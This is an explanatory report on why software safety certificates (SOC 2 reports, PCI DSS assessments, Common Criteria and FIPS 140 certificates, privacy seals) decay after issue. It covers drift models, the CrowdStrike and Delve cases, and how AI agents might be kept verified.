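# Why safety certifications for software go out of date, and how AI agents and their tools could be kept verified

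## What a software certificate claims and how it stops being true

A software certificate is a reviewer's statement that a program, or the organisation running it, met a stated set of requirements. This broad definition includes audit reports, app store approvals, government security certifications and the badges that mark a browser extension as trustworthy. People rely on certificates because they can seldom check for themselves. A government agency buying a firewall cannot practically audit its internals, as Patel (2026) observes in *SoK*, a review of how security evaluations go wrong, so it trusts a laboratory's examination instead. The laboratory examined one version of the firewall, in one configuration, during one period. The certificate remains in force even after the vendor ships a new version, an administrator changes a setting or somebody discovers a new attack.

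The certified state is the exact version, configuration and conditions that the reviewer examined; the deployed state is whatever is running for users now. Drift is any difference between the two that the certificate does not record. A certificate decays when its claim stops being true over time, whether because of drift or because of events outside the software. A point-in-time review happens once, and its result stands until a fixed date or indefinitely. Re-verification means checking again that the claim holds, and it is continuous when it happens after changes as well as on a schedule. Decay is a bigger problem for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, usually through software tools. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks.

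### The parts of a certificate

Checking things against standards is called conformity assessment. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, describes the usual sequence, in which someone examines an object against requirements, gathers evidence, and issues an attestation if the evidence is good enough. For software, it helps to break the attestation into five parts: the object, the requirement, the evidence, the conditions under which the claim is valid, and the party relying on it.

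A certificate covers less than most buyers suppose. Patel stresses that a certificate under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, covers one version of a product in one configuration, and may exclude the product's most-used features. With an AI agent, it is hard even to define what is being certified. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that an agent that retains information across sessions may stop behaving as it did when it was approved. This can happen even if the developer hasn't changed the agent.

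A product can meet every requirement in a standard that doesn't address the buyer's concern. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a standard for the electrical safety of a coffee pot's cord, which doesn't help a buyer worried about the heating element. Evidence of conformity comes from tests, inspections and audits, and an inspection generally demonstrates conformity only for the items inspected or the batch they came from. This works well for kettles because a factory tries to make them identical, but a software company releases a new version because it differs from the old one.

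Certificates most need to state the conditions under which they remain valid, and an expiry date does this badly because it is unrelated to what happens to the software. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to name the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how users access the system. The certificate would then be flagged or downgraded automatically after a material change. They concede that nobody yet agrees on how large a change must be to count as material.

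The relying party comes last, and may be a purchaser, a user or sometimes another program. Patel complains that certification is a tool for the moment of purchase, while everyone downstream treats it as evidence about daily operation. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for the field's vocabulary, defines formal remedies, including surveillance, which is the systematic repetition of checks to keep a statement valid, and suspension and withdrawal for statements that no longer hold. But Carnahan and Phelps note that surveillance is optional in some certification programmes. Withdrawal also doesn't protect anyone who doesn't hear of it, so revocation, as used here, includes making the relying party stop relying on the certificate.

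### Four ways for a certificate to be false

The plainest reason a certificate stops being true is that the software changes. Operators often have little choice about this. When a vendor patches a certified product, Patel writes, its users must either install the patch and leave the certified version behind, or stay on the certified version with a known vulnerability. An operator who updates only for security also takes in a good deal of unrelated code. *Open or Sneaky?* (2021), a study of security releases in open source packages, cites an earlier analysis of 231 such releases on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. The median release changed 219 lines, about 10 of them related to the security fix.

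A certificate can also go out of date when the software stays the same but the threats or dependencies around it change. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reads the EU's Cyber Resilience Act as requiring that a product have no known exploitable vulnerabilities at the moment of assessment. An unchanged product can later fail the same test because someone has since discovered a vulnerability in it, and AI systems that hunt for vulnerabilities now make such discoveries quickly. Dependencies can decay more slowly. *Secure Software Development in the Era of Fluid Multi-party Open Software* (2021) gives the example of a community project whose secure coding practices deteriorate after it loses a key developer. In multi-agent systems, an agent may depend on other agents. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes certifying the terms that agents use with one another, and acknowledges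 that updating one agent's model can invalidate a certified term.

In other cases, control of the software passes to someone else. MITRE's *Application Versioning* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes attackers who compromise a developer's account and so gain users who already trust the app. A sale can have the same effect, and some buyers of browser extensions have made them malicious. The program may be unchanged on the day of the transfer, but users no longer have grounds to expect the next version to resemble the last.

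The remaining failure is a claim that was already false when the reviewer issued it. *sec-certs* (2023), a study of security certification practice, found a product that was certified with three publicly known vulnerabilities. The vendor fixed them three years later in a maintenance update. Faster re-checking might have exposed the error sooner, but the remedy is a better first examination. Treating such cases as decay would lead people to expect too much from re-verification.

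Whether a certificate's claim became false or was false from the start depends on how the requirement was worded. Researchers found that some chips certified at high assurance levels had a flaw, known as ROCA, in how they generated cryptographic keys. A claim of "no known vulnerabilities" would have been true when the certificate was issued and become false when researchers published the flaw. A claim that the chips could resist a highly capable attacker, which Patel says the evaluation did make, would have been false all along.

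### Updates, hashes, signatures and pins

Most drift comes from automatic updates. A program periodically checks its vendor's server for a newer version, then downloads and installs it, usually without asking the user. On balance this improves security, because it fixes vulnerabilities on machines whose owners would never install the updates themselves. It also means that the deployed software is whatever the vendor last sent.

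The failure of CrowdStrike's security software in July 2024 shows how an update can bypass certification without changing the version number on the certificate. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company puts each new Windows release of its sensor, the program that watches for attacks, through Microsoft's hardware certification tests with the content files current on that date. Content files contain detection rules. They arrive from the cloud between releases, and CrowdStrike classes them as configuration data rather than code. In version 7.11 of the sensor, released in February 2024, one type of rule defined 21 input fields, but the code supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's own testing missed the mismatch because the test rules accepted any value in the 21st field. On 19 July, a new content file required the sensor to check the value in that field.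 The sensor read past the end of its data and Windows crashed. The release submitted for certification already contained the fault, but the content file that triggered it did not exist until July.

A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Under SHA-256, a widely used method, the hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing a single character anywhere in a large program changes its hash just as much. Two people who compute the same hash can be confident that they have the same file.

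A digital signature ties a file to a publisher. The publisher keeps a secret number, the private key, and gives out a matching public key. To sign a release, the publisher computes its hash and combines that with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. The signature doesn't show whether the file is safe. An honest vendor can sign a faulty update without knowing it, and a thief who has the private key can produce equally valid signatures. CrowdStrike's July file came from CrowdStrike, so a check on its origin would have passed it.

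Pinning goes further, because the relying party records the hash of the version that the reviewer approved and refuses to run any other. This would stop an attack in MITRE's catalogue in which the attacker publishes a harmless app, waits for it to gain users and then ships malicious code as an update. MITRE recommends that companies allow only approved apps on their phones. If the approved list contains only names, the malicious update gets through because the app's name hasn't changed, but a list of hashes would block it. Pinning also blocks repairs, so someone has to review and approve each new version promptly. Files that aren't pinned can still change and cause failures. If a customer had pinned the CrowdStrike sensor but let its content files update freely, the customer's computers would still have crashed. After the incident, CrowdStrike began releasing content in stages and let customers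 choose when and where to accept it.

### How fast a certificate decays

Suppose a vendor releases a new version every week, and each release has a 1% chance of breaking the certified property. The probability that the property survives a year of releases is 0.99^52, or about 59%. For a team that ships ten times a week, or 520 times a year, it is 0.99^520, or about 0.5%. The probability falls below one half at the 69th release, which comes after sixteen months at the slower pace and seven weeks at the faster one.

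Audits limit the damage. Let breakages arrive at an average rate of r per year (here 52 × 0.01 = 0.52), and let an audit every T years find any breakage, which the vendor then repairs at once. At a time t after an audit, the probability that something has broken is 1 − e^(−rt). Averaging this over the interval from 0 to T gives the expected share of time out of compliance:

1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

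| Time between audits | One release a week (r = 0.52) | Ten releases a week (r = 5.2) |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 22% | 81% |
| Three months | 6% | 44% |
| One month | 2% | 19% |
| One week | 0.5% | 5% |

When rT is small, the formula gives roughly rT/2, because a breakage happens, on average, halfway between two audits and goes undetected until the second. Safety engineers use the same integral for equipment such as emergency shutdown valves, which can fail without anyone noticing until the next test. In their lecture slides, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand interpret the result as either the share of time the device is down or the chance that it fails when someone needs it. Applied to software, the second interpretation means that a buyer who consults a yearly certificate on a random day has a 22% chance of relying on a false one. In the slides' worked example, a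 component with about a 1.75% chance of failing in a year is down less than 1% of the time if it is tested annually. Annual testing suits this component because it fails roughly thirty times less often than the software in the model.

Certificates are less likely to be out of date if software is re-evaluated more often, but full evaluations are too slow for that. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), an interview study, judged current certification practice incompatible with frequent releases. It conjectured that more frequent evaluation would leave smaller differences between evaluated versions, letting evaluators reuse more of their earlier evidence.

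The 1% is an assumption, and the nearest measurement is higher. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) tracked language models as they repeatedly repaired infrastructure code, the files that describe how to set up cloud servers and networks. Of 4,440 repair steps, 24.8% introduced at least one security regression. A stricter count that excluded ambiguous cases left 231 steps, or about 5%. These figures do not replace the 1%, because such repair loops differ from ordinary vendor releases, but they undermine the assumption that a repair restores the certified property and breaks nothing else.

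Audits also miss some breakages. *Imperfect Proof-Testing* (Rausand and Lundteigen) splits failures into those a test can reveal and those that stay hidden until a fuller test. If automated monthly checks catch 80% of breakages and a complete yearly audit catches the rest, the share of time out of compliance is roughly 0.8 × 0.52 × (1/12)/2 + 0.2 × 0.52 × 1/2, or 7%. Yearly audits alone would give 22%, and monthly audits that caught everything would give 2%. Three quarters of the 7% comes from the fifth of breakages that the monthly checks miss.

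Breakages are not independent either. Rewriting the login system carries more risk than correcting a spelling, and some regimes sort changes by risk, as aviation does in deciding when developers must requalify their software tools. Vendors also differ, even though their certificates look the same. If half of them never break the property and half break it in 2% of releases, the average is still 1%, but after a year of weekly releases the property certainly holds for the first half and has only a 35% chance of holding for each vendor in the second.

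The model fails completely against an attacker, who can choose when to act. A malicious update sent the day after a yearly audit would run for nearly a year before the next one. Unpredictable audits are the natural response, and *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes them for AI agents, along with a trust score that decays exponentially after certification at an assumed rate. Its formula makes a spot audit more likely the longer an agent has gone without one. This is sensible for accidental drift, but it makes an audit least likely just after the previous one, when an attacker would choose to strike. With a constant daily chance of an audit, an attacker would have no safer day to choose, but a malicious version would still run until an audit caught it.

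## Company audits: SOC 2 reports and privacy seals

The calculations in the last section assumed that audits take place on schedule and that auditors examine what they claim to. Neither assumption is safe for company audits, in which an outside reviewer checks how an organisation runs its systems and handles data. The best-known example in US software is the SOC 2 report, which many large customers demand before buying. In June 2026, the compliance company Scytale used billboards and an LED truck during New York's Tech Week to remind startups of this demand. *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing* (Constantin, 2026) describes the campaign's message as "your prospect just asked for SOC 2, and you don't have it".

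### What a SOC 2 report covers

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, and an independent accounting firm examines the company and signs the report. A control is anything a company does to reduce a risk, such as closing an employee's account on the day they leave or having a second engineer review each code change. The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system handles data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company decides whether to add the others. The company also writes its own list of controls to meet the criteria, so two companies with clean reports may have quite different controls.

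A Type I report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls, as designed on one date, would meet the criteria if people followed them. A Type II report also covers how the controls operated over a past period, usually between three and twelve months. For the rule about closing accounts, a Type I auditor reads the procedure and confirms that it exists, while a Type II auditor might also pick 25 of the people who left during the period and check when each account was closed. Outsiders can easily miss the distinction. *DocuSend Completes SOC 2 Type I Examination* (2026) and *GruntWorx Completes SOC 2 Type 2 Examination* (2026) appeared in CPA Practice Advisor within six weeks of each other, under almost the same headline.

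Both types of SOC 2 report assess a company's controls, not a particular version of its product. If a company ships 500 releases during a Type II period, the auditor checks a sample of the changes to confirm that somebody reviewed and approved each one. This doesn't establish that the releases were secure. The advantage is that an ordinary update doesn't invalidate a claim about how the company makes updates. But the report gives customers no version number or content hash to compare with the deployed software, and a harmful release could go through the proper approvals without contradicting the report.

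### Where the gaps open

If a company's Type II period runs from July 2025 to June 2026 and a customer reads the report in May 2027, the newest evidence is more than ten months old and the oldest is nearly two years old. Companies often cover the time since the period ended with a bridge letter, in which management states that it knows of no material change to the controls since then. The auditor does not test or sign this statement. A customer can therefore learn from the letter only about drift that management has noticed and is willing to admit, which is probably not the drift that should worry the customer most.

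A SOC 2 report can also leave out subcontractors' controls. Most online software runs on another company's cloud servers, and the report can list only what the auditor assumed that company would do. The customer then needs the cloud company's own report, which has its own period and exclusions. A report can instead include a subcontractor's controls, but only if the subcontractor cooperates with the audit.

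A SOC 2 report covers only the systems in its description, so it leaves out any that the company adds later. If the company launches an AI assistant a month after the audit period ends and connects it to the same customer records, nobody has examined the assistant, although the company's SOC 2 badge looks the same as before. The accounting firm KPMG's guide *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) advises readers to evaluate a report's scope, the rigour of its testing and its findings before relying on it. That is sound advice, but it can only help with systems that existed when the auditor set the scope.

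### Payment-card security between assessments

The best measurements of what happens between audits come from a different regime, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which applies to organisations that accept, store, process or transmit card data. Version 3.2.1, in force until March 2024, had 12 key requirements and 252 more detailed ones, and companies had to meet all those that applied to them throughout the year. The formal assessment takes place once a year. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* uses interim assessments, which assessors carry out some months before the formal one. Nearly all the companies it covers had passed an earlier formal assessment.

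| Year | Companies with every control in place | Average share of controls not in place |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

In 2023 only about one company in seven was fully compliant at the interim check, though most were close. The average shortfall was 4.5%, equivalent to about 11 of the 252 detailed requirements. But a single lapsed control makes a certificate of full compliance false, so such a certificate would have been false for about six in seven companies on the day of the check.

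The 14.3% also rests on a small sample. The 2023 percentages for the 12 key requirements are all consistent with a sample of 63 companies, of which nine would have been fully compliant. That gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 25%. The 2022 sample appears to have been about half that size. Verizon warns that the data may not represent all companies, and attributes part of the 2023 fall to the work of moving to version 4.0 of the standard. Verizon also sells payment-security assessments, so it has some interest in the problem looking serious. I would put little weight on the size of the latest drop and much more on the whole series, because even in the best year nearly 45% of companies were not fully compliant.

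Companies were least likely to keep up the requirement to test their security regularly. In 2023, 47.6% met it in full, which makes sense for a task that someone has to repeat all year. The share of companies that fell short of the requirement to keep an inventory of the systems that handle card data rose from 17% in 2022 to 28% in 2023. A company without a current inventory can't tell an auditor which systems it has added.

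Verizon also describes companies that neglect their controls for most of the year and repair them just before the formal assessment. The last section's model didn't account for this. When companies do this, the assessor sees the controls at their best, so a pass is weak evidence about the other eleven months. But we can't tell from the interim figures how much of the shortfall was decay, because some controls may also have been missing at the previous formal assessment.

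These rates don't carry over to SOC 2. PCI DSS prescribes the controls, so assessors can count failures the same way everywhere, but under SOC 2 each company writes its own list of controls. Type II reports record the failures auditors find, but companies normally share the reports in confidence, so researchers can't easily pool them.

### TRUSTe's missing annual checks

TRUSTe sold privacy seals, which websites displayed to show that they met its standards for handling personal information. It told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year. In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, the check was supposed to include looking for material changes to a site's privacy policy, so skipping it meant that changes made since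 the last check could go unnoticed.

TRUSTe settled for $200,000 and agreed not to misrepresent its certification process. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reported that TRUSTe's chief executive called the problems isolated. The company said the missed reviews were under 10% of the total. Consumer groups thought the payment, which comes to less than $200 per missed review, was far too low to deter anyone. MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC* quotes the commission's reply that the sum was a significant portion of what clients had paid for those reviews.

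If TRUSTe missed checks at random, the harm may have been modest. In the last section's model, with weekly releases that each have a 1% chance of breaking compliance, skipping one annual audit in ten raises the expected share of time out of compliance from 22% to about 25%. Repeatedly skipping the same clients would do more damage, because their problems could go unnoticed for years. The FTC's case concerned TRUSTe's own promises and did not establish how many of the unchecked sites had broken their privacy promises. Visitors could not tell from the seal whether TRUSTe had rechecked a site, because it looked the same either way.

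### Were sites with seals more trustworthy?

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, asked whether visitors could learn anything from the seal in the first place. Adverse selection is the tendency of the worst candidates to be the most eager to apply, as when people who expect to fall ill buy the most health insurance. A dubious website has more to gain from a seal than a famous one does, and it will get one if the certifier checks little.

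Edelman compared TRUSTe's membership list with ratings of about half a million popular websites from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's automated systems visited sites, signed up with single-use email addresses and installed any software on offer. The company marked sites down for sending junk mail or distributing spyware, among other things. Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of sites without one.

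A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold one than untrustworthy sites are:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data the left side is 0.17% and the right side is 0.38%, so a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less on seeing the seal. The result held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity, and when the comparison included only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

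TRUSTe (2006) had rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, that all the others had to change something first, and that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. It also said that one of the four bad examples Edelman highlighted was on its customer list by mistake and had never held a seal. SiteAdvisor was measuring something other than compliance with TRUSTe's rules, which didn't limit how much email a site could send. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argued that SiteAdvisor's tests were closer to what users cared about. The study is therefore better evidence that people misread the seal than that certified sites were breaking TRUSTe's rules.

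Edelman also applied then-current ratings to past membership lists. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was rated untrustworthy, against 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. The rise therefore reflects which sites joined and left, and can't show whether any site became worse after certification. Checking the same weak requirements more often would not have fixed the problem.

A rival seal from BBBOnLine, which examined applicants more closely, did better on the simple comparison, with 3 of its 287 sites (1%) untrustworthy. Three sites are too few to be confident of a difference, and the estimate for sites with forms or downloads was worse for BBBOnLine, though also not statistically significant. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

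### The Delve affair

In March 2026 a group of anonymous former customers accused Delve, a startup that sold software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and other certifications, of faking compliance. Inc. reports that Delve had claimed more than 1,000 customers that January. In *Delve*, the group, DeepDelver (2026), analysed files from a spreadsheet that had been publicly accessible in late 2025 and linked to hundreds of draft audit reports.

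In a SOC 2 report, the company being audited describes its system and lists its controls, and its management vouches for the description. The auditor must design the tests, record the results and write the opinion. DeepDelver allege that Delve wrote the auditor's parts as well, and that the audit firms signed whatever they received.

They found 494 SOC 2 reports among the files, and 493 of them contained the same awkward sentence about security software on employees' devices. By itself, this shows only that the company descriptions came from a common template, which might be lazy without being fraudulent, though the figure has been widely cited as proof that the reports were nearly identical. The auditor's parts are more damaging. According to DeepDelver, some drafts contained test results and a final opinion before the customer had supplied a description of its business. Rows in the spreadsheet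 filled with random letters such as "sdf" had produced drafts with those letters in place of the company's name.

All 259 Type II reports included the conclusion that one control was untestable "because there no security incidents reported during the engagement", with the same missing word. All 259 also recorded no significant staff changes and no departing customers. If each company had a 5% chance of losing a customer during its three-month period, the chance that none of the 259 did would be 0.95^259, or about one in 600,000.

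Delve's chief executive told customers that the claims were false, that human error had exposed the document, and that their audit reports remained valid. Delve has also denied generating reports, according to Development Corporate, and DeepDelver say Delve told one customer that drafts were only a starting point. Standard wording in a draft would be harmless if an auditor later replaced it with real findings. But DeepDelver say the final reports they compared had the same text as the drafts, apart from a signature. They name only a few such comparisons, so there is less evidence about final reports than about drafts.

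Delve said in a statement on 4 April that continuing cybersecurity and forensic investigations had kept it from commenting earlier. By then it had parted ways with Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed it, according to Infinity Compliance. AICPA does not appear to have announced any finding or sanction in the affair, and it has limited power over software companies anyway. Oliver notes in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that state boards govern individual accountants and that the US securities regulator gets involved when public companies are affected, which leaves it unclear who checks the reports that private companies use to win contracts.

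If the allegations are true, the reports were false when issued rather than outdated, and repeating the same process a year later would have produced another false report. Some accounts also linked Delve to LiteLLM, an AI software project that suffered a malware attack, and said that LiteLLM held certifications obtained through Delve. Even if it did, that would explain little about the malware, because a genuine SOC 2 examination looks at a company's controls and would not have inspected the infected release. An honest auditor might still have noticed weak controls over publishing.

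The affair reveals more about buyers. DeepDelver say that quite a few large customers never opened their report and just ticked a box. Others sent detailed questions, and DeepDelver's company lost sales because it couldn't answer them honestly. A careful reader could find errors in a single report, such as a control about holding cyber insurance whose test result concerned security incidents instead. But only someone comparing many reports could see the suspicious repetition. A large purchaser or a professional body could collect reports and compare their wording by computer at little cost.

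### Who pays the certifier

In each of these schemes, the organisation under review pays the reviewer. Edelman observes that a certifier earns a fee for approving a site and nothing for refusing, and that tougher standards discourage renewals. Buyers could correct this by rejecting weak reports, but many only want a report to keep on file. Corporate Compliance Insights describes purchasing teams that stop checking once they see an auditor's signature. A cheap, quick, lenient audit then suits both the seller and the buyer's purchasing department, while the people whose data is at risk have no part in the transaction.

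Prices in the Delve story fit this account. DeepDelver say Delve first quoted their company $15,000 for SOC 2, then settled for $6,000, which also covered a second certification and a 200-hour security test. An audit contact later offered them both certifications for under $2,000. At $50 an hour, that would buy less than 40 hours of work for the two audits. Customers were partly responsible too. DeepDelver admit that their own company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate and kept quiet when answers based on them went to a client.

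Auditors reply that their profession has rules against this. The firm that signs a SOC 2 report must be independent of the company and of whoever set up its controls, and it risks its licence and reputation if it breaks the rules. Members of AICPA's own SOC 2 working group criticised template reports in the Journal of Accountancy in February 2026, a month before the Delve story broke. One of them, Jeff Cook, said that a report a customer rejects is "not worth the paper it's on". The auditors' argument depends on customers rejecting some reports. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (IANS, 2026) notes that companies relying on flawed certifications may themselves face liability, which gives them a reason to start reading the reports. Edelman proposed making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes to discourage leniency. The question of lenient certifiers will also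 arise with AI, since AICPA is now backing a certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

Compliance software has legitimate uses, despite the Delve affair. KPMG says automated platforms make SOC 2 more efficient and accessible but can't replace the auditor. A well-built platform connects to a company's cloud accounts and staff directory and reads their settings daily or hourly. It can detect that someone has made a database public or switched off two-step login, and it can test every account, where an auditor would sample 25. For such controls, the interval between checks falls from a year to a day. The US government already expects its cloud suppliers to monitor their systems continuously.

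The software monitors only the systems that someone has connected to it, so it misses a forgotten server. It can confirm that a file of board minutes exists but not that the board met. Some platforms may check less than they appear to. DeepDelver say that most of Delve's connections were forms for uploading screenshots, and that its public "trust page" listed a full set of security measures before their company had done any work. The alerts go to the company under review. If one of its databases becomes public, the company may know within the hour, but its customers keep relying on last year's clean report unless their contracts require the company to tell them.

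## Common Criteria: a certificate for one version in one configuration

Unlike a SOC 2 audit, which examines a company and doesn't tell customers which version of a product the report applies to, Common Criteria certifies one exact version. Governments and regulated industries use these certificates when they buy firewalls, operating systems, passports and other security products. More than thirty countries belong to the arrangement for recognising them, and US agencies need them for national security systems. According to Patel, an evaluation costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes months or years, so the vendor may be selling a newer version by the time it ends.

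### From security target to certificate

The vendor first writes a document called a security target. In it, the vendor describes the product, lists the security claims for the laboratory to test, and draws a boundary around the part that the laboratory will examine. The laboratory assumes that everything outside the boundary works as it should. For example, if the vendor assumes that the customer's staff directory will check passwords, the laboratory does not test those checks. Many vendors start from a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for a type of product, such as smartcards.

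An accredited laboratory, which the vendor chooses and pays, then sets up the product by following the vendor's instructions. This should produce the evaluated configuration, the exact settings the certificate will cover. The evaluator tests the claims one at a time. Patel, who used to do this work in a US laboratory, describes a security target that lists twelve combinations of encryption methods when the device offers only nine. Much of the work is trying things that should fail, such as connecting with a deliberately broken digital certificate, and checking that the device refuses for the right reason.

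The evaluator also looks for vulnerabilities. The depth of this search has traditionally depended on the evaluation assurance level, which runs from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means more evidence and closer examination, not more security features. The US has dropped these levels and now requires each product to match the protection profile for its category exactly. Evaluators working from such profiles search public sources for known flaws, then test whether an attacker with limited time, ordinary equipment and public knowledge could exploit them. This testing may be much less demanding than buyers expect when they hear "penetration testing".

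Finally, a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. It publishes the security target and a summary report, but the laboratory's detailed findings stay confidential. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, Masaryk University researcher Mariia Bakhtina says that a certified product meets the criteria the vendor claimed, within the scope the documents define.

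### How the certified state differs from an ordinary installation

That scope can be narrow. *sec-certs* cites a certified network camera that was evaluated on the assumption that its local network was safe. According to the certification report, attackers had "no chance to connect any malicious devices" to it. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the camera's network connection, where most buyers would expect an attack. The same paper mentions a version of Windows certified at EAL4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile.

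Even a customer who accepts the assumptions may never reach the certified configuration. Vendors often put the necessary settings in a separate Common Criteria supplement. Patel writes that administrators set up the product from the ordinary manual and can run it for years without learning that the supplement exists. Some settings don't survive a restart unless the administrator takes an extra step to save them. An administrator may also leave the certified configuration later for sensible reasons, perhaps to let one old machine connect with an outdated encryption method, and the product keeps working without any warning that it is no longer in that configuration.

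Patel's account draws on public documents and one person's experience at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and doesn't estimate how common these problems are. But the proposed remedy is easy enough to be worth adopting anyway. Vendors could add a command that shows the administrator whether the product is currently in its certified configuration, and some already supply tools that do this.

### The patching dilemma

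A customer who installs a security patch is no longer running the certified version, but without the patch the product still has a known flaw. For most customers, patching is clearly the better choice, because they bought a certified firewall to keep attackers out. The choice is harder for an organisation whose contracts or procurement rules require a certified version, because an inspector can check a version number much more easily than they can assess the risk of running old code.

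Common Criteria has a procedure for this problem, called assurance continuity. The vendor lists the changes and assesses their effect on the certified claims in an impact analysis report. If the changes are minor, the certification body can extend the certificate to the new version through a maintenance update, without repeating the evaluation. If they are major, the laboratory must re-evaluate the product, though it can reuse earlier results that still apply.

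In 2025, the EU wrote this distinction into law for its own Common Criteria scheme. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* classes a change as minor if it does not adversely affect the assurance expressed in the certificate, and as major if it may do so. Editorial corrections are minor, but several minor changes can together count as a major one. The regulation's introductory text gives fixing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change.

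The most urgent patches therefore need the slowest form of approval. This is arguably reasonable, because the first evaluation missed the flaw and a hurried repair could introduce another. But until re-evaluation finishes, customers must either install the uncertified fix or keep running the version with the known flaw.

For vendors that release new versions every week, Patel suggests certifying either the process that produces the builds or a small core that rarely changes, but says neither idea has yet become a workable scheme.

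### Cryptographic modules and FIPS 140

The US government's FIPS 140 standard covers only the cryptographic module, the part of a product, in hardware or software, that performs encryption and related tasks. A module is validated at one of four security levels, and the validation does not extend to the application around it. Customers often overlook this limit, but it helps with patching because a vendor can repair the application without changing the validated module.

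A flaw inside the module brings the dilemma back, since the laboratory hasn't tested the repaired module. The two schemes can also delay each other. In US Common Criteria evaluations, the product's encryption algorithms need their own validation from NIST. Patel says an evaluation stops if that validation predates a patch in the software the vendor is shipping.

FIPS 140 validations also lapse when the standard changes, even if the module's code stays the same. The current version, FIPS 140-3, came out nearly 15 years after its first draft. Matyas (2025) noted in *Developing security targets for novel cryptography* that the previous version, FIPS 140-2, would remain valid for some uses until September 2026. According to March 2026 slides from the *sec-certs* project, only 950 to 1,000 of the more than 5,000 FIPS 140 certificates were active.

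### Matching certificates to known flaws

Until recently, it was hard to tell how certified products as a group had fared after certification, because the evidence was spread across thousands of PDF files written by different vendors and national bodies. The sec-certs project at Masaryk University built software to collect and read these files.

For the study, the software gathered records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates from the official portal. It converted 10,712 documents to text and used 472 search patterns to pick out details such as certificate numbers, encryption methods and assurance levels. It then tried to match each product to the US National Vulnerability Database, which links each published flaw to standardised records of the affected products. A match required the same vendor, agreeing version numbers and sufficiently similar product names.

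The researchers checked a random sample of 100 matched certificates by hand and found that 89% of the proposed matches were right. But the software matched only 684 certificates, or 13% of the total, to a product record. Smartcard makers seldom report flaws through this database, and the software linked just two distinct flaws to 23 smartcard certificates, so the researchers left smartcards out of their statistics. The counts for other products are best read as minimums.

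The researchers found 362 certified products with at least one published vulnerability. About 41% of the vulnerabilities became public before the certification date and 59% afterwards. In 40% of cases the disclosure came while the certificate was in force.

The software matched flaws to the certified version, so the flaws behind the 59% were mostly in the product already when the laboratory examined it, but nobody had published them yet. The figure therefore reflects what this report calls decay through new knowledge. It leaves out drift, meaning changes to the product after certification, because a flaw that first appears in a later, uncertified version wouldn't match.

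The 41% figure also doesn't prove that laboratories approved products with known vulnerabilities. A vendor may have patched the certified build without changing the version number used for matching, or the flaw may be in a part of the product that wasn't evaluated. The public documents often don't show which is the case.

Products evaluated at higher assurance levels had about as many published vulnerabilities as the rest (rank correlation −0.02), but their vulnerabilities were less severe on average (rank correlation −0.28). The researchers call relationships of this size strong, which seems generous, since a correlation of −0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the rankings. It also doesn't show that stricter evaluation caused the difference, because vendors who pay for a higher level may write more careful code to begin with.

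Certification bodies seem to have rarely withdrawn certificates early in response to flaws. The researchers found 43 certificates that were valid for less than a year, which suggests they may have been withdrawn, and only two of those had a published vulnerability.

### Do maintenance updates fix flaws?

To see whether assurance continuity helps in practice, the researchers looked for maintenance updates issued after a vulnerability had appeared in a certified product. They read the 25 they found that discussed vulnerabilities. One left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual to ensure that the feature stayed switched off. Several included the claim that the flaws were outside the scope of the certificate, but the reasons appeared only in the confidential impact analysis report. Another was the update mentioned earlier, which fixed publicly known flaws three years late.

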